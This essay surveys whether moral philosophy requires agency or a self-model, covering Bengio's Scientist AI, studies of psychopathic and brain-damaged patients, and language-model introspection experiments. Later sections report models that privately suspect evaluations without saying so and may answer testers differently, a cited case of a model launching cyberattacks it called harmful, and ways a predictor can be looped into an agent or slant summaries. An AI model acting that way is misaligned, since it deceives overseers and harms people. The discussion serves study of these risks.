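4. There are far too many theories to list, so a neural network learns to approximate this average by practising on examples that the world model generates.

Suppose surgeons ask whether a heart valve will last ten years, and only two theories are left. One has a weight of 0.8 and gives the valve a 90% chance. The other has a weight of 0.2 and gives it a 40% chance. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. A system that picked the theory with the higher weight would answer 90%, which is overconfident.

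Given the theories and the data, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. This is a good reply to Gwern. Scientist AI still has to select which theories to examine, but it does so to get closer to a fixed mathematical target, and it has no preference about how the world turns out.

It is unclear whether such a system could match an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that these methods had handled only short theories in particular domains, and that the system could miss good theories. They compared it to someone with poor sight trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they suggested giving it every theory that human scientists have proposed. In philosophy, this would give the system a wide knowledge of existing ideas but would not guarantee that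 it produced new ones.

A missing theory can distort the answer as well as limit it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AI safety*, Byrnes explains that Bayesian updating converges on the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses. A complete description of the real world can't be among them, because it would have to include the computer doing the updating. Philosophers face a more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose a system considers only two views of the pig question, that benefits decide it and that pigs have inviolable rights. Even if both are wrong, their probabilities still add up to one, so every argument against rights makes the system more confident that benefits decide. Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, works with hypotheses that make definite predictions about some things and none about others. A moral hypothesis of this sort might be that hurting animals for fun is wrong,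 leaving open whether medical trials are.

### What would count as data for a moral theory

To weigh a theory, Scientist AI has to estimate how probable the data would be if the theory were true. An astronomical theory assigns probabilities to telescope readings, but it is not obvious what data the theory that pigs have rights would assign probabilities to.

Ruthenis starts from people's judgments about cases. People often feel that an act is bad without knowing what they are reacting to, and they can find out by varying the case. Someone who feels bad about stealing can imagine a theft that nobody would ever discover. If it still feels bad, her reaction is not just fear of being caught. From several such findings, she can infer something more general, such as that she doesn't want to hurt people. An AI system with enough reports of people's reactions could do much of this work.

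Ruthenis concedes that choosing the data involves an "ought". For example, a person working out which values a society should strive for might leave out the values of violent criminals. The essay treats this as a decision about inputs and the rest of the work as purely descriptive, but the choice of inputs can settle most of the answer. Someone has to make a moral judgment about how much weight to give to pig farmers, to people who have never seen a farm, or to surgeons whose careers depend on animal trials.

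The judgments may also have nothing to do with moral truth. The theory that people excuse whatever they grew up eating, for example, might predict what they think about pigs better than any moral theory does. Bengio and colleagues want their system to distinguish between someone writing a sentence and the sentence being true, and to treat its truth as a possible hidden cause of the writing. That makes sense for "this valve leaks", because leaks cause people to report leaks, but moral realists and their critics disagree about whether the wrongness of an experiment ever causes anyone to call it wrong. Later events cannot correct the system either. Carlsmith points out that we can observe moral opinion changing and converging, but that this doesn't settle whether the consensus is right.

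The preference for short theories also causes problems in ethics. If a theory of rights with sensible exceptions takes twenty more bits to write down than "Do whatever produces the most pleasure," it starts out about a million times less probable. Few moral philosophers would give brevity that much weight. Length also depends on the language used, and a language with one word for "violates a right" could make the rights theory the shorter one. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not answer it for science, let alone for ethics.

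So Scientist AI could not decide by itself whether the valve trial is wrong. It could estimate how often results in pigs hold for people. It could also work out what follows if certain judgments count as evidence, but people would have to say which judgments count.

### Letting people choose the questions

People could supply the goals more generally. The committee asks a question, the system answers, and the committee decides what to ask next. Together they form an inquirer with goals, although the machine has none. Tsuzuki's *Possibilities and Limitations of AI in Philosophical Inquiry Compared to Human Capabilities* discusses the objection that doing philosophy takes a drive arising from one's own needs. This arrangement answers that objection too, because a philosopher who writes an encyclopedia entry only because an editor asked for it is still doing philosophy.

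One drawback is that people slow the process down. If they account for half the time it takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only make it twice as fast. Gwern considers this limit crippling in stock trading, but a committee that meets once a month can tolerate the delay.

People might also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human choices could become a handicap in philosophy as well, but this would be much harder to detect than in chess, where players find out who won. A committee that chose a worse question over the best one might never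 learn of its mistake.

Alternatively, people might stop choosing the questions themselves. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. A research assistant could do much the same by setting up a loop that asks "What should we ask about pigs next?", submits whatever question comes back, and runs overnight. The loop as a whole chooses steps toward a goal, so it has some agency even if the predictor inside it has none. But its goal comes from the research assistant, concerns one question, and disappears when the loop stops. That seems to be enough agency for much of the research that Gwern and Byrnes have in mind. The system could still have no interest in what the committee decides, provided that its training had not given it other goals.

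### What a self-model would do for a philosopher

If a philosopher spends three years writing a book and rejects appeals to what is natural in chapter 2, she must not rely on one in chapter 9. She could rely on memory to avoid this, but a written list of her claims would work as well, and probably better. Someone has to compare each new argument with the list, but a program can do that without representing itself as the author.

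Noticing that claims are inconsistent doesn't depend on whose claims they are either. It is hard for anyone to reconcile eating bacon with the view that hurting an animal needs a good reason. Bengio and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's coherence by the probability that all its statements are true together. Their system keeps no memory between questions, but its answers should still roughly agree because they come from the same world model. The calculation can show that three claims conflict, but the person who holds them has to decide which one to give up.

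A philosopher also needs to know how far to trust her own reasoning. Ruthenis thinks wisdom is mostly this knowledge. A wise person reaches a conclusion and then asks how conclusions of that sort have usually turned out. In one of the essay's examples, a reader with an early appointment decides at one in the morning to read just one more chapter. The decision seems harmless, but the reader keeps making it until 6:40. A week later the same reasoning seems just as good, and a wise reader would distrust it and go to bed.

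People can keep a record of a machine's mistakes, and they may well be more honest about them than the machine would be. But mistakes in philosophy rarely become obvious. People could instead record how often the system changes its verdict when they reword the question, or withdraws an argument after an objection. Both are signs of unreliability, though a system could show neither and still be consistently wrong. Scientist AI, a design without situational awareness, would itself learn how much to trust its outputs, so even it would include a small self-model. Experiments are needed to find out how well today's language models can judge their own reliability.

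Accepting a conclusion sometimes changes the person who will judge the next one. Ruthenis imagines a pacifist who can earn a million dollars for each pill that makes them 1% more willing to kill. Taking ten pills sounds safe, and the money could go to charity. But the person who decides about the eleventh pill is already 10% more willing to kill, and may see no harm in going to 20%. Philosophical arguments can work like this when each small concession makes the next seem reasonable. Notes written before the first concession would help, as would a colleague who never made it. A system that starts afresh with every question is safer in this respect, because its standards do not drift.

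A self-model seems hardest to replace when the question is about the inquirer's own position. Anthropics is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as particular observers. Its best-known puzzle is the doomsday argument. Very roughly, 100 billion people have been born so far. They will make up half of all people if the eventual total is 200 billion, but only one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. So a person who treats herself as a random member of all humanity, past and future, should multiply her odds in favor of the smaller total by 1,000.

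A program can do this arithmetic for "someone born in 1990" without any information about itself. The dispute is over whether people should treat themselves as random members of humanity, which is a question about a rule for anyone. The program would need facts about itself only if the question were about the program, such as what it should infer from the existence of a million copies of it, and a user could include those facts in the question.

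The same is true of much of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a criminal can blackmail Alice, who calmly weighs the consequences, or Carol, who is known to become violent when threatened. Alice is the better target because she would pay. If Carol adopted her policy deliberately to deter blackmail, her apparent irrationality benefits her. An adviser can work this out for Carol from a description of her and of what the criminal knows.

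An adviser's own influence is harder to leave out. A published election forecast can change the election. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. That would keep the system from steering events, but it creates a problem in ethics. If thousands of hospital committees read the same system's arguments about pigs, their later judgments are partly a result of those arguments, and treating the judgments as independent evidence would count the arguments twice. People could in principle keep track of which judgments the system had influenced, though this would be difficult once the arguments had spread.

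### Extending human concepts in the human way

Most of the discussion so far has assumed that good philosophy is the same for any inquirer, which Carlsmith doubts. He describes much of philosophy as working out how human concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. For example, philosophers once proposed that knowledge is justified true belief. Then they considered cases like that of someone who reads the right time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge, so the analysis needs revision.

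Carlsmith suspects that different alien species would converge on similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because the technology either works safely or does not. They might not converge on how to extend "honest" or "wrong" to new cases. Teaching an AI to extend such concepts could then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. This is one reason he worries more about whether AIs will be disposed to do human-like philosophy than about whether they will be able to. A very advanced AI would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might extend its own concepts differently.

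That disposition need not involve agency. A calculator, for example, is disposed to add. A predictor trained on enough human philosophy might reliably extend concepts as people do without having any goals. Carlsmith would like training examples of people who meet a philosophical problem in the middle of doing something, as well as arguments from academic papers. A predictor could learn from those examples too, such as a nurse's account of deciding whether reassuring a frightened patient was dishonest.

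The disposition Carlsmith cares most about is more demanding. He imagines an AI that can foresee that people will give opposite answers depending on how it explains a situation. It cannot ask them which explanation would be manipulative, because asking raises the same problem. An AI that notices the question of manipulation without being asked, thinks it through as people would want, and acts on the answer has agency in the ordinary sense.

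A system that only answers questions needs goals and a self-model less, because the user has already noticed the problem. Its answers could still be manipulative. A bare probability is hard to slant, but a committee would also want an explanation, and writing one means choosing what to mention. Gwern relays researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary could omit the drawback people care about most.

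If human-like philosophy really is peculiar to humans, a non-agentic system could do it another way, by predicting what people would conclude after long reflection. What a group of people would conclude about pigs, for example, is a fact about those people, and a good enough predictor could estimate it, however hard it is to find out. The user would supply the disposition by choosing to ask that question. But Carlsmith points out that different people would extend their values differently even on reflection, so the user would also have to say whose reflection to predict. A farmer and an animal-rights campaigner could both ask the same system what "we" would conclude, each meaning people like themselves, and get opposite answers that were both correct.

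## Studies of people who reason about morality without the usual feelings or motives

Psychologists have tested whether people who seem to care very little about right and wrong can still tell the two apart. Philosophers follow this research because such people may be real examples of the amoralist, someone who judges an act wrong but does not care. If people with blunted feelings judge moral questions about as well as everyone else, there is one less reason to think that a system with no feelings must be bad at moral philosophy.

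Most of the research concerns two groups. The first is people with psychopathy, a personality disorder. They feel little guilt or empathy and tend to be dishonest and impulsive. The second is patients who lost much of their capacity for guilt and compassion as adults, usually after a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain.

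### Telling moral rules from conventions

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published the most influential study of psychopathy and moral knowledge. He adapted a test for children, which Neil Levy describes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014). A psychologist tells a child about a pupil who talks in class and another who pulls someone's hair, then asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking would be fine but that pulling hair would still be wrong. Blair gave his version to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in secure British hospitals, and the psychopathic patients distinguished much less between the two kinds of act.

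Blair's psychopathic patients tended to say that even breaches of convention would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. One might expect the opposite mistake from people who feel nothing for victims, which is to treat hitting as just another rule that a teacher can suspend. The patients may have been unable to tell moral rules from conventions. But they were also in a secure hospital, and had a good reason to condemn everything if they thought their answers could affect their release.

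Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed that incentive. They showed 109 prisoners a list of 16 acts, told them that other people had rated exactly half of the acts as morally wrong, and asked them to pick out those eight, so the prisoners could not condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some of the narrower traits that make up the psychopathy score did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

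A prisoner could do well on this version just by guessing what other people call wrong, and a language model could pass in the same way. One study tested personal and social standards separately by asking some American online workers whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, the results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The prisoners' results therefore support the modest conclusion that feeling little guilt does not stop an intelligent person from learning which acts others regard as moral wrongs.

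### Psychopathy and sacrificial dilemmas

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, used harder questions. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. In seven, the harm is impersonal, as when someone diverts a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it is personal, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the train. A separate stress test suggested that the psychopathic men had flat emotional responses, since their cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly, while the other men's did. All three groups endorsed impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly on either.

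The paper's title claims more than these data can support. With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On four of the eleven personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, the psychopathic men said yes more often by 20 to 40 percentage points. Also, the researchers asked "Would you do it?", and a man can say he would push someone while thinking it wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked French students about choice and judgment separately, and gave the result in their title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*.

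In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016), Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used sacrificial dilemmas, and others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This implies that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers (0.14 squared). That may be an overestimate, because the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Only about one participant in ten was an offender or a psychiatric patient. The rest were mostly students and members of the public, so the analysis is better evidence about mild psychopathic traits than about severe psychopathy.

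It is also unclear whether the unusual answers are mistakes. For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the sign of a deficit. By that measure, Zack, the utilitarian philosopher in Sparrow's story, would look morally impaired. A man may agree to push the stranger because he thinks five deaths are worse than one, or because the stranger's death does not bother him, and he would give the same answer in both cases.

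Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and largely miss judgments about causing distress, where feeling should matter most. When they asked about emotional distress and physical harm separately, they found that psychopathic traits did affect people's judgments. An interviewer once asked a psychopathic sex offender in prison why he had not empathised with his victims, and the man replied that they were frightened but that he did not really understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

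He could presumably have said that it is wrong to terrify people, but he seems to have lacked a sense of how bad it is. This supports a narrower version of Véliz's claim that understanding harm takes feeling. Someone may not need feeling to know that a pig's fear counts against a medical trial, but may need it to judge how much the fear counts. But the offender went wrong partly by trusting his own experience over his victims' accounts, and he would have done better to rely on the accounts. A system that had never felt fear would have only such accounts to rely on.

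### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

People who lost their moral feelings in adulthood provide a different test. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients with prefrontal damage on both sides of the brain to twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. Five of the six prefrontal patients had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had a milder loss. Their intelligence was largely intact, and one had an IQ of 143.

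Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios, and the groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral ones or the 11 that involved impersonal harm. The remaining 21 involved personal harm. Eight of these were easy for the comparison groups, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every patient said no to all eight. The other 13 were hard, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. On these, a patient's odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of a healthy person and 5.4 times those of someone with damage elsewhere in the brain.

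Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules they already knew, some against harming people and others in favour of the greatest overall benefit. These rules give a clear answer about abandoning the baby but conflict about smothering it, where most people's aversion decides their answer. If this is right, a system that had learned people's stated rules but not their aversions should do well on easy cases and give odd answers on hard ones, which moral philosophers spend much of their time on. But the experiment can't establish that the patients' answers were worse, since utilitarians would say that aversion misleads everyone else.

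Patients with this damage also tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. This error is harder to defend. Suppose a woman puts what she believes is poison in a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people would condemn her strongly, while someone who looked only at the outcome would see little wrong. A lack of feeling may not be the cause of the error. According to the review, these patients struggle to consider anything beyond what they currently perceive, including other people's intentions. A language model given a written description of the woman's intention need not have that problem.

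### Whether the patients believe what they say

The philosopher Adina Roskies used such patients to argue against motivational internalism, which ties sincere moral judgment to motivation. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argued that internalists must either weaken their claim until it is no longer interesting or make a substantive claim that the patients disprove. On her account, the patients judge correctly what they ought to do but are not moved to do it.

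An internalist can answer that the patients do not really make moral judgments. Michael Cholbi argued in 2006 that they understand moral concepts and reason well but may not believe the premises they reason from, just as a defence lawyer can work out what follows from her client's innocence without believing in it. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that this cannot explain how the patients answer plain moral questions the way other people do. Someone who accepts that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong too, cannot say whether selling people is wrong unless she also accepts that enslaving them is wrong.

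Cholbi also argued that the patients are poor at interpreting other people's beliefs, so their reports of their own beliefs are unreliable. Roskies answered that they mainly have difficulty reading emotions from faces and voices, and that this is compatible with knowing what a belief is. A person can also know that they believe something without being able to attribute that belief to anyone else. Fermat, for example, knew that he believed his last theorem, although he had no grounds for thinking that anybody else did.

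Roskies has a good case that the patients hold moral beliefs, but a weaker one that those beliefs leave them completely unmoved. Stephanie Leary, in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017), disputes that the neuropsychological evidence supports the second claim. These patients make poor decisions in many parts of their lives, not only moral ones. A patient who squanders his savings probably wanted to keep them, so one who breaks a promise may have had some motivation to keep it too. Most internalists require only some motivation, and the patients' answers to hypothetical questions cannot rule that out.

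Her argument against Cholbi does not carry over to language models. A model will readily produce the sentence "it is wrong to sell people", but it could do so by predicting what people usually say, without accepting any premise about slavery. It would then be using "wrong" in inverted commas, which Cholbi explicitly did not accuse the patients of doing. Even if people can hold moral beliefs without motivation, that is no evidence that a text predictor holds any.

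### How these people learned morality

Roskies thinks that people need the ventromedial region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares this with damage to the hippocampus, after which patients cannot form new memories of facts but keep their earlier ones. This would explain why people injured as adults answer most moral questions normally, while injury early in life prevents people from learning moral concepts. If so, a system that never had feelings might have a poorer grasp of moral concepts than someone who lost their feelings as an adult.

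The evidence about early injury is thin. Roskies cites a 1999 study by Anderson and colleagues, which examined only two adults, both injured before they were 16 months old. Psychopathy is also evidence against a strict version of her view, because its signs usually appear in childhood, yet psychopathic prisoners can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But these prisoners grew up among people who cared about the difference and corrected them. Language models also learn from people who cared about it, but only through their writing. None of these studies can show whether a group whose members all felt nothing could start a moral tradition or keep one going for long.

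All the participants also had goals and a self-model. A psychopathic prisoner wants to get out, which is why Blair's results are so hard to interpret. He also has a body that can be hurt, and a view of himself and his interests. The brain-damaged patients have strong feelings in some situations. When another player in a game offered them an unfair share of some money, they rejected it unusually often, apparently out of anger. These studies therefore provide evidence about inquirers with little guilt or empathy, but little evidence about whether an inquirer needs goals.

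The tasks were also much simpler than philosophical research, and a person with no talent for philosophy could do well on all of them. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about cases that somebody else had written, or ranked reasons from a list. Nobody asked them to find a new objection to the argument about infants and pigs, or to decide which question a hospital committee should discuss first.

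### Whether ethicists live by their conclusions

Professional ethicists carry out original moral inquiry, which raises the question of whether their skill depends on living by their conclusions. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they also had direct evidence of what the professors did.

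Ethicists had stricter views on some of the questions. 60% of them thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals such as cows and pigs was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. But the ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight matters, and they were not clearly less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal.

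This suggests that people can be good at moral argument without being unusually good at acting on their conclusions, so a system that never acts on its conclusions might be good at moral argument too. But the survey compares groups that all behaved about equally well, and none of them was indifferent to morality. A philosopher who feels guilty about eating pork may still have spent years on the ethics of eating meat because the question matters to her.

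Her own diet may also affect how she argues. Wanting to reject a conclusion can bias her, but it can also make her search harder for a flaw in the argument. A system with no stake in the conclusion would lack that reason to search, so people would have to ask it to look for flaws or do so themselves.

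## Experiments on agency and self-knowledge in current language models

Researchers can better test whether an inquirer needs goals or a self-model in language models than in human participants, because they can alter the models' internal workings and train them in different ways. But how much a model's philosophical work reveals about non-agentic systems depends on how much the model represents about itself and how consistently it pursues goals.

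### Planting a concept in a model

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of a self-model. A model may correctly call itself a language model just because its developers trained it to. In his 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for better evidence by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report about that state changed too.

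A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the network to the next. The main experiment worked like this:

1. Ask the model to "tell me about" a word such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that roughly stands for bread.
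3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject a thought into the model's activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the bread pattern to the activations while the model answers. On control trials, add nothing.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the thought at the most effective strength and in the most effective layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before naming it, so that it could not work out the answer by reading its own output. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

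A 20% success rate without false alarms is more impressive than it sounds, because a model that was guessing would almost never name the right word. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. But the model still failed in four out of five trials, even though the instructions told it what to look for. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

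Later work suggests that the ability is fairly crude. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models, which could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Developers can also train part of the ability. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fairly small model learned to report injected concepts and then correctly reported a concept about volcanoes that had not been in its training.

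Lindsey also tested base models, which have only learned to continue text. These models often claimed to detect a thought when he had injected nothing, and none identified concepts more often than it gave false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when a model answered as the assistant its developers had trained it to be. They concluded that the ability emerges largely from this later training rather than from the initial training on text.

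A base model is probably a better test than a chat model of whether philosophy needs a self-model. But it may still represent more about its own state than its answers show. Given a conversation about injected thoughts, it continues the way such conversations usually go, which in most stories means that someone detects the thought.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to a philosopher's need to keep track of what she has claimed. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced answer, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. The model was therefore relying partly on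 its earlier internal state to tell its own words from words he had inserted.

That is a modest form of keeping track of one's claims, since it involved one word in one short conversation and Lindsey could cause it to fail. None of these experiments tested whether a model can accurately estimate how often its philosophical arguments fail.

### Suspecting a test

A self-model can also include knowledge of one's situation, such as whether one is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure does not measure how well the model can tell tests from ordinary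 use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%.

It matters more whether the suspicion changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's activations and had a judge score each audit transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

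A model's answers often don't reveal that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Using this method, they found cases where Opus 4.6 represented the situation as a test without saying so.

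Like the psychopathic patients in Blair's study, a model that detects signs of an ethics test may give the answer it predicts the testers want, and give a hospital committee a different one. Good scores on ethics tests are therefore harder to interpret. The strongest chat models are also poor examples of systems without a self-model, because they represent their own situation well enough for it to affect their choices.

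### Whether a model's values stay the same

A system whose aims changed whenever someone reworded a request would have little agency. One way to look for stable aims is to compare the values a model expresses in different settings. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) did this with 309,815 conversations, across three models and 20 languages, in which users had given Claude a subjective task. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values each conversation showed, and the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

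Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that one person shows Claude in Hindi and another in Russian. Because the tone of the feedback differs, the two may not form the same view of the plan's quality. Among the models, Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, while Opus 4.7 more often challenged their assumptions and warned them of risks.

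These results don't show that Claude lacks stable goals. The average differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations, and many of the "values", such as warmth and brevity, are closer to manners than to goals. A doctor who is gentle with one patient and blunt with another may want the same thing for both. Still, a committee seeking a verdict on the valve trial would have reason to ask in more than one language, because the framing of an answer can change how strong an argument seems.

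Some of a model's values seem to depend on who trained it. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers on scenarios that required trading one value against another, and examined the scenarios on which the models disagreed most. Claude models favoured "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity and objectivity" more consistently than the others. Other values showed no clear pattern by developer.

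Anthropic wants Claude to have a stable character, and in training it uses *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company hopes Claude will have. But Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. What a model says about right and wrong may also fail to guide what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model often launched cyberattacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

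Good philosophical work by a chat model is hard to use as evidence for either side. The model's developers have trained it to behave like someone with values, so it is not clearly a system without goals, but those values may not be stable enough to make it clearly an agent that cares about the answer.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can treat its actions as its own and answer for them. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that a random pick is not a choice, and that reasoning models only repeat this process over more steps. If he is right, even a model that works on a problem for days lacks this kind of agency, and any good philosophy it wrote would show that philosophy doesn't require such agency.

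But Keshet's kind of agency demands much more than the plain sense, in which a model has a goal if it keeps fixing a program until it runs, whether or not anyone could blame it for the result. He also claims that models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow what they produce. Lindsey's forced-answer experiment counts somewhat against this, because whether the model disowned "bread" depended on its earlier internal state. Keshet could reply, fairly it seems, that disowning a word is much less than standing by a claim.

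### Changing the persona

An easy way to vary a model's apparent self is to assign it a persona in the prompt. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) did this using an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. The respondents had rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements, such as "Electrons exist," concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chat model from OpenAI, to answer as each of the 535 people.

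The instructions for a physicist included only the person's field, years of research and type of work, while those for a philosopher named the position the person favoured in the debate. The model's average ratings for each statement differed from the human averages by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. As in the human data, physicists leaned further towards realism than philosophers, though the gap was smaller. The match for philosophers is less surprising because the instructions included their positions.

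The averages don't show how differently people's and the model's answers were distributed. People's ratings were often spread across the whole scale or bunched at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value. The model therefore reproduced the average opinion of a profession much better than the strong disagreements within it, and most philosophical argument is about those disagreements.

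Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also report that the model's positions were more coherent than people's. They measured coherence by reversing the ratings of anti-realist statements and then checking how close together all of a respondent's ratings were. Someone who answered 50 to everything would get a perfect score, because 50 reversed is still 50. Part of the model's apparent coherence may therefore come from avoiding extreme answers.

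The study provides little evidence about whether a self-model improves philosophy. It measured how closely the answers resembled human opinions, and an answer can be typical of physicists without being well argued. It did not compare these answers with the same model's answers without a persona. The same trained chat model also produced every answer, so the instructions changed the character it played but not whether it had goals or knew anything about itself.

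### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates agency or a self-model as a cause of better philosophy. Lindsey compared base models with chat models, but only on detecting injected concepts. Even a direct comparison of their moral arguments would be hard to interpret. A base model given a moral question may produce more exam questions instead of an answer, because exam questions often appear in lists. A chat model would do better partly because it has learned to answer what people ask, which doesn't require a self-model.

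A better experiment would start from one base model and train four versions of it. All four would learn to answer questions, study the same philosophy and use the same amount of computing power. They would differ in two respects:

1. To vary the self-model, researchers would give two of the versions accurate information about themselves, including what they had claimed earlier and how often their arguments had survived criticism. The other two would get the same amount of information about a different system.
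2. To vary agency, researchers would train one version from each of those pairs to pursue a research question over many steps, deciding for itself what to read and which objection to follow up. The other version in each pair would answer a series of questions that a separate program chose, with the same number of steps.

The result would be four versions of the model, one with only agency, one with only a self-model, one with both, and one with neither. Researchers would then have to check that the training had worked. They could ask each version to predict its own mistakes, and could block an agentic version's first approach to see whether it found another way to reach its goal. Without such checks, the four versions might write equally good essays only because the training had changed very little.

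Some tasks should be short and others long. A short task might be to find a new objection to the argument about infants and pigs. A long one might be to defend a position on animal experiments over a whole book without contradicting earlier chapters. Philosophers would grade the results without knowing which version wrote them.

If the self-model helped only with the long task, researchers could repeat that task and give every version a written list of the claims it had made. If the advantage then disappeared, the list would be an adequate substitute for that part of a self-model. If the advantage remained, that would be good evidence that a self-model does something for a philosopher that notes cannot. Similarly, if the agentic versions did better only because they chose better questions, researchers could choose the questions themselves and see how much of the gap that closed.

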